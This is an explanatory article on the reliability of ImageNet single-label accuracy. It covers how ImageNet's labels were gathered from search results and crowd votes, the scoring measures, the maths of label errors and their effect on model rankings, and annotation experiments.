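# Is ImageNet single-label accuracy a reliable measure of classifier quality?

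## How each ImageNet image came to have one label

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and chooses the best-fitting class, such as "tiger" or "school bus", from a fixed list. It scores every class on the list, and the class with the highest score is its first guess. The organisers of an annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, fixed the usual list of 1,000 classes in 2012, and the images that go with it are called ImageNet-1k.

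Research groups normally report a new classifier's top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which its first guess equals the ImageNet label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) still describes this as the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition, fourteen years after the organisers released the labels.

Top-1 accuracy presupposes that a photograph has one right answer. That is true of a close-up of a tennis ball but often not of a photograph of an office, which ImageNet still gives only one label. The labeling procedure was a little odd, because no one ever looked at a photograph and decided what to call it.

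### From dictionary to search engine to vote

ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 per class. It also has 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, and 100,000 test images, 100 per class, according to the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The test labels are not public, so researchers compare their models on the validation set, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) explains. Each validation image therefore accounts for 0.002 percentage points of accuracy, and each class for 0.1 percentage points.

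The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into sets and arranges the sets in a tree. "Husky" sits under "working dog", which sits under "dog". Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, set out to find 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun sets. For the first ImageNet challenge, in 2010, the organisers chose 1,000 of these sets by drawing at random and removing obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach" because the beach had no clear boundaries in the picture, and in 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. About 120 of the 1,000 classes are now dog breeds.

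The rule for choosing classes was that none could be an ancestor of another in the tree. Russakovsky and colleagues describe the result as a list without overlap, but two classes that are separate in the tree can still appear in the same photograph. "Car wheel" and "sports car" satisfy the rule, for example, yet most photographs of a sports car also show a wheel.

The builders collected candidate images for each class from image search engines. Their queries were the class's WordNet synonyms, often with a word from the parent class added. WordNet defines a whippet as a dog of the greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Deng and colleagues estimated that search results at the time were only around 10% accurate on average, so the team collected far more images than it needed. After removing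 duplicates, it had an average of over 10,000 candidates per class.

Every photograph had its label before any person checked it. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, the label is the WordNet entry that the search query was based on. A photograph found by a search for whippets could either enter ImageNet as a whippet or be left out.

The team used people only to remove bad candidate images, and hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a batch of candidates with the definition of one class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked whether each image contained an object of that class. The instructions encouraged workers to accept images regardless of clutter or other objects, because the team wanted variety. The team did not show workers the other classes or ask them to suggest a better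 label.

Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes needed depended on the class. The team had at least ten people judge a sample of images from each class and used their answers to estimate how reliable a given tally was. Two votes in favour and none against gave a confidence of 0.97 that an image showed a cat, but only 0.83 that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. The validation and test images went through the same procedure up to three years after the training images, and the organisers split them randomly between the two sets.

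An ImageNet image's original label is the search term that found it, kept after workers voted yes or no on whether the term matched the photograph. Workers could not correct a label, so if a search for one breed of terrier returned a photograph of another, they could only reject the photograph or accept the wrong label. The list of labels includes 24 breeds of terrier. Tsipras and colleagues doubt that non-experts could have caught such mix-ups, and when they asked new annotators the same yes-or-no question, many accepted several incompatible labels for one object.

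ImageNet's builders had an independent group verify images from a sample of classes at every depth of the tree, and the group found 99.7% of the labels correct. For the challenge, Russakovsky's team checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, again 99.7% correct. Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the whole validation set, judge about 12% of its original labels incorrect. The test and validation images come from the same pool, so the images themselves can hardly explain the difference. It more likely comes from how the labels were checked, because people tend to accept a plausible label that is already attached to a photograph unless they have to choose between it and similar classes. Even if 99.7% of the labels were correct, that would mean only that each label fits its photograph, and several other classes might fit it too.

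The organisers knew that a photograph can show more than one thing, but they gave each image only one label because complete labelling would have taken too much work. It means asking about every class for every image. For a smaller task in the same challenge, with 60,000 images and 200 classes, the organisers calculated that this would take 12 million questions, 80 times the effort of giving 150,000 images one label each. With 1,000 classes, those 150,000 images would need 150 million questions. ImageNet (2010), the rules for the first competition, included a formula for any number *n* of labels per image but set *n* = 1 "for this initial version of the competition". ImageNet (2012) repeated the formula and again set *n* to 1. The 2012 labels are the ones still in general use.

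### Three ways to count a right answer

Suppose there are *N* images. Write $y_i$ for the original label of image *i*, and $g_{i1}, g_{i2}, \dots$ for a model's guesses in order of confidence. The expression $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(g_{i1} = y_i)$$

$$\text{top-5 accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(y_i \in \{g_{i1},\dots,g_{i5}\})$$

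Both need only the original labels. A third measure, multi-label accuracy, needs someone to go back to the images and draw up, for each of them, a set $V_i$ of all the classes that correctly describe something in it. These are the image's valid labels, and such a new round of labelling is a re-annotation. The model still gets one guess, but any valid label will do:

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(g_{i1} \in V_i)$$

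Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* and called their version of this measure ReaL accuracy, after their "Reassessed Labels".

Take a photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse on it, and let its original label be "desk". The valid labels are all four. Here is how four imaginary models would fare on it:

| Five guesses, most confident first | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
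|---|---|---|---|
| desk, monitor, keyboard, mouse, printer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| monitor, keyboard, desk, mouse, printer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| monitor, keyboard, mouse, printer, laptop | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| printer, laptop, desk, monitor, mouse | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the first model is correct under top-1 accuracy, although the next two also rank an object in the picture first. Multi-label accuracy counts all three as correct. Top-5 accuracy also counts three of the four models as correct, but one of them is the last model, whose top two predictions, a printer and a laptop, are not in the picture. It is counted because its third prediction is "desk". A model that recognised all four objects perfectly and named one at random would match the original label one time in four.

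Similar ImageNet images of a desk with a computer can have different labels. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) includes a validation image of this kind whose original label is "desk". Beyer and colleagues show one labeled "monitor". Kisel and colleagues show one labeled "computer mouse", in which objects from at least 11 other classes are visible. The labels most likely differ because the images came from three different searches.

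The organisers introduced top-5 accuracy to address this problem. Russakovsky and colleagues describe an image that shows a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". An algorithm cannot determine which fruit was labelled, so the rules let it name up to five objects and counted it right if the original label was among them. The organisers also computed top-1 error and a "hierarchical" error, which treated confusing two dog breeds as a smaller error than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the competitors in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5.

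Allowing five guesses helps with the apple, but it also unintentionally raises scores on groups of similar classes. ImageNet-1k has five classes of turtle (mud turtle, box turtle, loggerhead, leatherback and terrapin). As Shankar and colleagues point out, a classifier can guess all five for any picture of a turtle, which would give it a top-5 accuracy of 100% on turtles even if it couldn't tell them apart. If it chose its first guess at random from the five, its top-1 accuracy would be about 20%, a much fairer measure of how well it distinguishes turtles.

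### How one label fails

The desk is an example of the most familiar problem, where several objects could equally well provide the label. The label can also name something that few people would mention. Shankar and colleagues show a wedding photograph with a groom, a gown, a suit and a bow tie in the foreground, all of them ImageNet classes. Its original label is "picket fence", for the fence behind the couple. The workers who approved that label were correct that the picture contains a picket fence, but top-1 accuracy counts a model that answers "gown" as wrong.

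Other labels look right only until one sees the alternatives. Beyer and colleagues found a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". A worker shown a photograph full of feathers and only the word "quill" might well accept the label, but probably wouldn't if "feather boa" were also an option. These cases do more harm than the wedding example because they lower the score of a model that recognises the boa and raise the score of one that predicts "quill".

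Sometimes a label is ambiguous because two classes overlap. ImageNet has both a "laptop" and a "notebook" class. WordNet defines a laptop as a portable computer that fits on a person's lap and a notebook as a small, compact portable computer, so both definitions describe the same machine. According to Tsipras and colleagues, even the Wikipedia links given to the workers who checked the two classes overlapped. A model can always recognise such a computer and still have to guess which of the two labels ImageNet gives it.

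Some photographs also do not contain enough information to determine the right label. One validation image is labeled "lakeshore" but could as easily be a seashore, because the picture does not show enough of the water to tell. Neither more expertise nor a sharper image would help an annotator decide.

Multi-label accuracy handles the wedding, laptop and shoreline images by accepting more than one answer. For the feather boa, someone also has to remove the incorrect original label, "quill". A model's multi-label accuracy can therefore be lower than its top-1 accuracy on particular images, because it no longer gets credit for repeating a wrong original label.

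The measure is permissive because a crowded photograph has more correct answers than a plain one, so Volkov and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with single-label scores from the past decade. It also depends on who chose the valid labels and by what rules. For example, some photographs show nothing on the list of classes. Beyer's and Volkov's teams exclude these photographs, while *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counts every answer to them as correct. The same model may therefore get different multi-label scores under different labels or scoring rules.

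### Who takes the test, and what "reliable" could mean

Researchers now run three kinds of model on these images. A supervised model learns the 1,000 classes from ImageNet's labelled training images. A vision-language model learns to match images with text, and classifies an image by finding the class name that matches it best. A multimodal language model answers in ordinary words when given an image, and researchers must map that answer to a class.

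CLIP, the vision-language model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), matches a photograph to a class name by turning each into a list of numbers, using a separate part of the model for each. It picks the class whose numbers point most nearly in the same direction as the photograph's. For multimodal language models, Kisel and colleagues similarly convert the model's reply into numbers and take the nearest class name.

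The difference matters because a supervised model trains on more than a million labels that came from the same searches and votes as the test labels, so it can learn patterns specific to that procedure as well as what the objects look like. A model that has never trained on those labels has much less opportunity to learn those patterns.

Whether top-1 accuracy is reliable depends on what it is used for. One use is to take the score literally, so that 88% top-1 accuracy means the model correctly names something in 88 out of 100 photographs. The desk scenes and the feather boas are directly relevant to this use.

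Someone choosing between two models can use scores that are ten points too low, as long as both are too low by about the same amount, because the better model will still score higher. The organisers found that top-1, top-5 and hierarchical error all ranked models in the same order. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence because all three measures used the same original labels, so a fault in the labels would have affected all of them.

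The most demanding use of accuracy is to treat a rise in it as progress in recognition. If a model learned from framing or lighting which office photographs came from a search for "desk" and which from a search for "monitor", its top-1 accuracy would rise. It might overtake its rivals without recognising any object it had missed before. Labelling bias is the term for such regularities in which of several possible labels ImageNet happened to record.

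## What label errors can do to a score and to a ranking

Label errors can cause a classifier's correct predictions to be marked wrong or its incorrect predictions to be marked right. The two effects can cancel out, so a score can be nearly right even when thousands of predictions are marked incorrectly.

### Lost credit and false credit

Top-1 and multi-label accuracy score a guess differently only when it is valid but doesn't match the original label, like "gown" for the wedding photograph, or when it matches the original label but is invalid, like "quill" for the feather boa.

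Let *L*, for lost credit, be the share of images on which the guess is valid but differs from the original label. Let *F*, for false credit, be the share on which the guess matches an invalid original label:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(g_{i1} \in V_i,\ g_{i1} \neq y_i) \qquad F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(g_{i1} = y_i,\ y_i \notin V_i)$$

Write *T* for top-1 accuracy, *M* for multi-label accuracy and *B* for the share of images that both measures count. Then $T = B + F$ and $M = B + L$, and subtracting one from the other gives

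$$M - T = L - F$$

A small difference between top-1 and multi-label accuracy can therefore make label errors look less harmful than they are. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, a supervised model that led a public ImageNet leaderboard, on the 48,114 validation images that contain at least one ImageNet class. Its top-1 accuracy was 91.33% and its multi-label accuracy was 91.38%, a difference of about 24 images.

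But the original label is invalid on 4,150 of those images. (Another 1,886 validation images show nothing on the list of classes. Together, the two groups make up the 12% of labels that Volkov's team judges incorrect.) EVA-02 gave a valid answer on about 1,400 of the 4,150 and lost credit each time, because a valid answer can't match an invalid label. So *L* is at least 2.9 percentage points. Since *L* and *F* differ by only 0.05 points, *F* must be at least 2.85 points. It can't be more than 5.7 points, because only about 2,750 images with invalid labels remain. Between 2.85 and 5.7 points of EVA-02's top-1 accuracy is therefore credit for wrong answers, offset by an almost equal amount of lost credit.

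For two models, 1 and 2, the same subtraction gives

$$M_1 - M_2 = (T_1 - T_2) + (L_1 - L_2) - (F_1 - F_2)$$

If the models lose the same amount of credit and gain the same amount of false credit, the last two terms vanish and the gap in top-1 accuracy is exactly right, however bad the labels are. Suppose instead that model 1 leads on top-1 accuracy. The ranking flips when

$$(F_1 - F_2) + (L_2 - L_1) > T_1 - T_2$$

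that is, when the leader's advantage from label errors is larger than its lead. Images on which both models make the same guess add equally to both sides and drop out. Whether a ranking is right depends only on the images where the models disagree, and on whether the errors there favour one of them.

### When errors fall at random

The most benign case is one in which errors ignore both the photograph and the model. Suppose every photograph has one true class. With probability *e*, the labelling process replaces that class with one of the other $K - 1$ classes, each equally likely. A model with true accuracy *A* can then score in two ways. It can be right and meet an intact label, which happens with probability $(1-e)A$. Or it can be wrong and meet a label that happens to be wrong in the same way, which has probability $(1-A)\,e/(K-1)$. Altogether,

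$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-e)A + \frac{e(1-A)}{K-1} = A\left(1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}\right) + \frac{e}{K-1}$$

Measured accuracy is a linear function of *A*. Suppose $K = 1{,}000$, $e = 0.12$ and two models have true accuracies of 90% and 88%. Their measured accuracies are 79.20% and 77.44%. Both scores are more than ten points too low, but the better model still leads, by 1.76 points instead of 2. The slope stays positive until 99.9% of the labels are wrong, so below that error rate the models would in principle still rank in the right order, given enough images.

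With a thousand classes, a model is very unlikely to match a randomly wrong label by chance, so nearly every model fails on those images. A 12% rate of random label errors therefore weakens a comparison about as much as discarding 12% of the images would. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, studied a similar trade-off for estimating the accuracy of a single classifier. They assumed a known mislabelling rate and a labeller whose errors are independent of the classifier's, and found that surprisingly few noisy samples can replace one perfect sample.

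Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive the same line in terms of error rates and check it with an experiment. They randomly changed 36% of the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained a neural network on the result. After each pass through the data, they compared the network's accuracy on noisy labels with its accuracy on clean labels, and the points fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

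They also prove that the guarantee holds only when errors are spread evenly in this way. For any other pattern of errors, there is some dataset and some set of models for which the model that scores best on the noisy labels is not the best one. Their example uses decision trees, which classify by a chain of simple questions, and labels of which 42% are wrong, with the errors running between particular pairs of classes. The tree depth that scored best on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best depth.

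The figures for EVA-02 show that ImageNet's label errors are not random. The original label is invalid on 8.6% of the 48,114 images, so if the errors were random, even a classifier that never gave an invalid answer could score only about 91.4%. EVA-02's answers are valid only 91.4% of the time, so the formula predicts a score of about 83.5%, but EVA-02 scores 91.3%.

The formula fails because the model and the labels tend to be wrong on the same images. EVA-02's prediction is valid on 97% of images with a valid original label, but on only 34% of images with an invalid one. On at least about a third of the images with an invalid label, it predicts that same label, whereas random errors would match it about once in a thousand times.

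A model could match a wrong label in at least two ways. A supervised model may have learned the mistake from training images with the same wrong label, or the photograph may look like the wrong class. Volkov's team found a sidewinder labeled "Saharan horned viper". Non-experts can barely tell the two snakes apart, and a model could confuse them for the same reason a worker did. Either way, the model gets credit for a wrong answer, and a model that correctly predicts "sidewinder" loses a point.

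EVA-02 and the original labels also have the same error rate on these images, 8.6%. Spam filters became at least as accurate as their labels much earlier. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz reported that labels from users or outside adjudicators contained more errors than the output of the best filters, including filters trained on those labels.

### When one model has learned the errors

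An invented test has 100 photographs, each showing one object. Twelve of the original labels are wrong in a systematic way, such as labeling school buses as passenger cars. Model 1 was trained on labels with the same systematic errors, while Model 2 was trained on labels without them.

| Photographs | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the label is right (of 88) | 79 | 82 |
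| Correct answers where the label is wrong (of 12) | 5 | 9 |
| Repetitions of a wrong label (of 12) | 6 | 1 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 85% | 83% |
| True accuracy | 84% | 91% |

Model 1 scores two points higher than Model 2 on top-1 accuracy, but its true accuracy is seven points lower. Label errors give Model 1 a nine-point advantage because it gets five points more false credit than Model 2 and loses four points less credit for correct answers. Model 1's score is only one point away from its true accuracy, so a check on Model 1 alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

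The same twelve errors affected both models' scores, and would have favoured neither if both models had learned the habit equally well. The risk is therefore greatest when comparing models with different training, such as a supervised model and a multimodal language model that has never trained on ImageNet's labels. Supervised models can also differ, because one may fit the quirks of its training labels more closely than another. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, calculate that on corrected ImageNet labels ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%.

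### Several right answers, one recorded

Rankings can also flip when every label is correct. Suppose a photograph has *k* equally valid labels, and a model recognises all *k* objects but has no information about which one ImageNet recorded. If it picks one at random, it matches the original label with probability $1/k$, or one in four for the desk photograph.

For a whole test set, let $s_k$ be the share of images with *k* valid labels. The expected top-1 accuracy of a model that recognises everything and picks at random is then

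$$\text{random-choice ceiling} = \sum_{k} \frac{s_k}{k} = s_1 + \frac{s_2}{2} + \frac{s_3}{3} + \dots$$

Volkov and colleagues' annotations allow a rough estimate of this. Of the 48,114 images, 31,448 have one valid label and 16,666 have several. Of the images with several, 6,411 have boxes around objects of exactly two classes, 3,476 of three, 2,027 of four and 3,840 of five or more. In the remaining 912, a single box has more than one label. Even if we assume, generously, that each of those 912 images has two labels and that no image has more than five, the random picker would match the original label on only 37% of the multi-label images. Its top-1 accuracy on all the images would be about 78%, even if every original label were valid.

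Supervised models score far above that, so they must be doing something other than picking at random. To see what, let $r_j$ be the probability that ImageNet recorded label *j* for a certain type of scene, and $p_j$ the probability that the model guesses it. If the two choices are otherwise unrelated, the chance of a match is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j r_j$$

If either set of probabilities is even, this comes to $1/k$. A model can only do better if the recorded labels favour some objects and its predictions lean the same way. For example, if office scenes with a desk and a monitor have the label "desk" 70% of the time, a model that always predicts "desk" scores 70% on them, and one that predicts each label half the time scores 50%. Both models recognise both objects every time and have a multi-label accuracy of 100%, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from predicting the label that ImageNet uses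 more often.

Some of those habits are reasonable. A search for "desk" probably returns many photographs in which the desk is large and central, so a model that names the most prominent object will beat the random picker without learning any labelling bias. A model that scores above the ceiling therefore has some information about which valid label ImageNet recorded. It may have learned to identify the main subject of a picture, or it may have learned a bias in the labelling.

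### Why a larger test set would not help

All of these problems differ from ordinary sampling error. If the validation images are a random draw from a much larger pool of similar photographs, another draw would give a slightly different score. For a model with accuracy *p* on *N* images, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that fluctuation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.00134$$

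at 90% accuracy. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 0.26 percentage points either way, or some 130 images. For comparison, about 6,000 of the 50,000 original labels are wrong.

The interval for the gap between two models is usually tighter than their separate intervals suggest, because both take the same test and tend to fail on the same pictures. If *b* is the share of images that only the first model gets right and *c* the share that only the second gets right, the standard error of the gap is

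$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}$$

With $b = 3\%$ and $c = 2.5\%$, the first model leads by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of 0.21. Treating the two scores as independent, at around 90% accuracy, would give a margin of 0.37. A half-point lead can therefore be statistically significant and still consist entirely of false credit.

More images reduce the random fluctuation in a score, but not the bias from label errors. If a model's false credit exceeds its lost credit by one point, its score will on average be one point too high, whether the test set has 50,000 images or five million that went through the same searches and votes. The larger set would only make the interval around that inflated score ten times narrower.

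### The case that rankings survive

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, give the strongest theoretical defence of noisy test labels. They ask how to spend a fixed budget of labels to find the better of two classifiers. Common practice is to have several people label each image and take the majority answer. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough budget, it is better to collect one label each for more images, even though single labels are less accurate than majority answers.

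Their basic model is simple. There are two classes. Images are independent draws from one distribution, and each label comes from an annotator whom the researchers draw at random. On every image, an annotator is right with a probability above one half. The true label is by definition the one that a majority of the whole annotator population would give. If annotators are right with probability *q*, if their errors are independent of the classifiers' errors, and if the better classifier's true lead is $\varepsilon$, the expected measured lead is

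$$(2q - 1)\,\varepsilon$$

The random-error formula applies here with $K = 2$ and $e = 1 - q$. At $q = 0.88$, a two-point lead shrinks to 1.52 points. Taking the majority of three labels raises the label accuracy to 96% and the measured lead to 1.84 points, a factor of 1.21. But the same budget then covers only a third as many images, which increases sampling error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. Sampling error grows more than the measured lead, so the budget is better spent on labeling more images once each. Dorner and Hardt prove this result only for sufficiently large budgets, but a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller ones.

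They then drop the assumption that the errors are independent, which matters more for ImageNet. Let *b* now be the share of images on which only the better classifier is right, and *c* the share on which only the worse one is. Let $q_b$ and $q_w$ be the accuracy of the labels on those two groups of images. The expected measured lead becomes

$$(2q_b - 1)\,b - (2q_w - 1)\,c$$

Since *b* is larger than *c*, the lead is certain to be positive if $q_b$ is at least as large as $q_w$, and Dorner and Hardt assume that it is. In words, labels must not be worse where the better classifier is the one that is right. (For their advice against majority votes they also assume that uneven label quality does not especially hurt the vote on images where the better classifier is wrong.)

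Small violations do not reverse the ranking. With $b = 6\%$ and $c = 4\%$, label accuracies of 80% and 90% still leave the better classifier 0.4 points ahead. If the first figure falls to 70%, the better classifier trails by 0.8 points. Dorner and Hardt point out that the probability of choosing the better classifier then goes to zero as the test set grows. This could happen, in their example, if the worse classifier trained on part of the test set. A supervised ImageNet model normally hasn't done that, but it has trained on labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels. If it repeats the errors in those labels, the test labels will be least accurate where a better classifier disagrees with it.

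The theorem is hard to apply to ImageNet for other reasons too. Dorner and Hardt leave open the case of more than two classes. They also define the true label by majority, so if most workers would accept "quill" for a feather boa, "quill" is the true label and the shared mistake doesn't count as an error. They advise designers to make sure first that labels are noisy rather than biased, and they say their advice doesn't apply to anyone who wants a precise accuracy figure rather than a ranking.

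Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. But he argues that models keep the same order from one dataset to another even though their accuracy figures change, and that rankings are therefore a benchmark's main scientific product. The research group goes further on the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* page, describing noisy labels as no problem for reliable benchmarking.

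Experiments support some of this. Toner and Storkey expected noisy labels to be a poor guide unless the errors were purely random. They used accuracy on noisy labels to decide when to stop training a neural network, on ten noisy datasets with six training objectives each. In 93% of the settings, the resulting network was as good as one chosen with clean labels, or too close to tell apart, even when the errors favoured particular classes. The decision-tree failure did not recur when they trained a neural network on the same data. However, they were choosing between stages of one network's training, and they had inserted the errors themselves by a known rule.

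Hardt's group relies more on ImageNot, a dataset of web images that they built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, except in size and number of classes. Its labels are much noisier, yet popular network designs ranked in the same order on both datasets. This is good evidence that a better design on ImageNet tends to be a better design elsewhere. But the group trained every design from scratch on ImageNot's own labels, so each had the same opportunity to learn the labels' quirks. A supervised model and a multimodal language model do not have the same opportunity when they are compared on ImageNet.

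## Experiments on how people validate labels

Label errors are most likely to distort classifier rankings when they follow a pattern that models can learn. ImageNet's yes-or-no vote on search results could have introduced such a pattern. Several research groups have since asked new Mechanical Turk workers similar questions.

### An early count of unfair errors

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, asked how many of a model's recorded errors people would accept as correct. When a model's top prediction for a validation image differed from the original label, they showed the image and the prediction to five workers and asked whether the predicted class was relevant to the image. They counted the prediction as correct if at least four workers said yes.

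| Model | Top-1 error | Error after the workers' votes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.39% | 17.93% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.53% | 14.37% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.85% | 10.87% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.69% | 9.47% |

More than half of ResNet-101's errors disappeared. The ranking of the four models did not change, but ResNet-101's lead over DenseNet-161 grew from 0.16 to 1.4 points. Stock and Cisse blamed ImageNet's collection process for not accounting for second objects, such as the wing that is usually visible in a photograph labelled "airliner". Based on top-5 accuracy, they considered ImageNet almost solved.

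The corrected accuracy figures are probably too high. Stock and Cisse asked workers only about guesses that differed from the original label, so models kept credit for wrong guesses that matched it, such as "quill". They also asked much the same yes-or-no question as ImageNet's builders. When they compared the workers' answers with their own on more than 500 questions, they found that four yes votes almost never approved a wrong guess. But that comparison can't catch mistakes that researchers and workers share, such as mixing up two similar snakes.

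Another of their experiments suggests that whether workers approve a label depends on how much of the image they see. The researchers altered images, too subtly for a person to notice, so that ResNet-101 would misclassify them. Workers agreed with 22% of the network's predictions when they saw the whole image and 31% when they saw only the patches that had most influenced the network. This is partly because a label that looks wrong for a whole scene can look plausible for a fragment of it.

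### The same photographs, two questions

Tsipras and colleagues tested how the question put to workers affects which labels they accept. They drew ten validation images at random from each class, 10,000 in all. To list the plausible labels for each image, they combined its original label with the top five predictions from each of ten models, ranging from the early AlexNet to the much more accurate EfficientNet-B7. This gave about 14 possible labels per image, which workers judged in two tasks.

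| | Yes-or-no task | Choice task |
|---|---|---|
| What a worker sees | 48 photographs and one class | One photograph and a short list of classes |
| What a worker does | Ticks every photograph that contains the class | Marks one class per object, then names the main object |
| Images | 10,000 | 6,761 |
| Workers per task | 9 | 9 |
| Pay per task | $0.20 | $0.08 |

The yes-or-no task replicated the vote used to validate ImageNet's labels. Workers saw a grid of 48 photographs and selected every one that matched a given label, such as "Lhasa apso". Each photograph appeared in a separate grid for each of its possible labels, so the researchers could compare how often workers accepted each label.

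A label's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) introduced this measure in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, when they repeated ImageNet's procedure to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. Images of well-known classes such as "African elephant" tended to have selection frequencies between 0.8 and 1. Images of "nail" (the metal fastener) scored much lower because workers often confused the class with fingernails.

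For the choice task, Tsipras and colleagues cut each list to a handful of labels and always kept the original. Workers who were unsure about an object had to pick the most likely class. Parts counted as separate objects, so a worker could mark both "car" and "car wheel". The researchers left out about 3,100 images on which no other label came close to the original, and 150 more on which no worker had accepted the original label.

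The researchers then had to combine the answers, because workers often gave one object different names. If one worker marked "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" and another marked "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", they inferred that the picture showed a ball and one dog. They gave the dog whichever breed name workers chose most often.

### How readily workers say yes

Workers in the yes-or-no task accepted another label at least as often as the original on nearly 40% of the images, and at least half as often on more than 70%.

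Workers accepted a rival label as often as the original on 40% of the images. A photograph with two objects can have two valid labels, so this doesn't mean that 40% of the labels are wrong. But workers saw several objects in only about 22% of the images, so on at least 18% or so, they accepted a rival label as often as the original despite seeing a single object.

Chance also makes rival labels match or outscore the original label more often than they should. If nine workers vote independently on each label, then about a fifth of the time a label that 70% of all workers would accept will score at least as high as one that 90% would accept. A typical image had about 13 rival labels, so this had many chances to happen. The original labels had also already been approved in an earlier vote, so an unusually low score for one of them is more likely to be bad luck. Tsipras and colleagues repeated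 the analysis with five workers per label, which should have made both distortions worse, but the results barely changed.

A flaw in the screening of workers may matter more. Each grid included at least five control images from the class in question, and the researchers discarded workers and tasks with too many missed controls, so a worker who selected every image would have passed.

Still, careless ticking is unlikely to explain everything. For some photographs in which workers saw only one object, they accepted as many as ten classes, each with at least two votes. Overlap between ImageNet classes may account for some of these cases, but not for those where workers accepted ten breeds for one dog.

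Workers accepted far fewer labels when they saw the alternatives together. Tsipras and colleagues counted the labels that at least two workers gave to the main object, and concluded that the confusion came from how the question was asked as well as from the workers' lack of expertise. Part of the drop is automatic, because nine workers with one vote each can give two votes to at most four labels. The drop also doesn't show that the remaining labels were correct.

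Other annotation projects provide more direct evidence that a proposed label attracts votes. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) reports this "default effect" on several datasets: annotators who see a proposed class choose it more often than annotators who don't. Suppose a share *B* of annotators would choose a class without prompting, and a share $\delta$ of the rest accept it once someone proposes it. The acceptance rate *A* is then

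$$A = B + \delta(1 - B), \qquad \text{so} \qquad B = \frac{A - \delta}{1 - \delta}$$

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) uses essentially this correction. With $\delta = 0.3$, an acceptance rate of 80% means about 71% would have chosen the class anyway, and a rate of 50% means only about 29% would have. The same project also tried a task that showed annotators no proposed class and mixed objects of every kind, so that they couldn't get into the habit of saying yes.

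### What the vote removed and what it left

The vote ImageNet used to validate labels removed gross errors. Most of the image search results were inaccurate, but Tsipras and colleagues found only 150 images in 10,000 whose original label no worker accepted.

The vote was much weaker against similar classes. Its effect on the ratio of right to wrong photographs is

$$\left(\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\right)_{\text{after}} = \left(\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\right)_{\text{before}} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

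Suppose a search for one breed of terrier returns 80 photographs of that breed and 20 of a similar one. Nine workers vote on each photograph, and it is kept if at least seven say yes. If each worker accepts the right breed 90% of the time and the similar breed 80% of the time, about 76 photographs of the right breed and 15 of the wrong one are kept, so the share of correct labels rises only from 80% to 84%. A photograph of an unrelated object, such as a bridge, would almost never be kept, even if one worker in twenty accepted it.

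So the workers decided whether a photograph showed roughly the right kind of thing, but which of several similar labels it got depended largely on the search engine. Tsipras and colleagues cautiously reach the same conclusion. They also found pairs of classes that workers couldn't tell apart but models could, probably because the search results for the two classes had little overlap.

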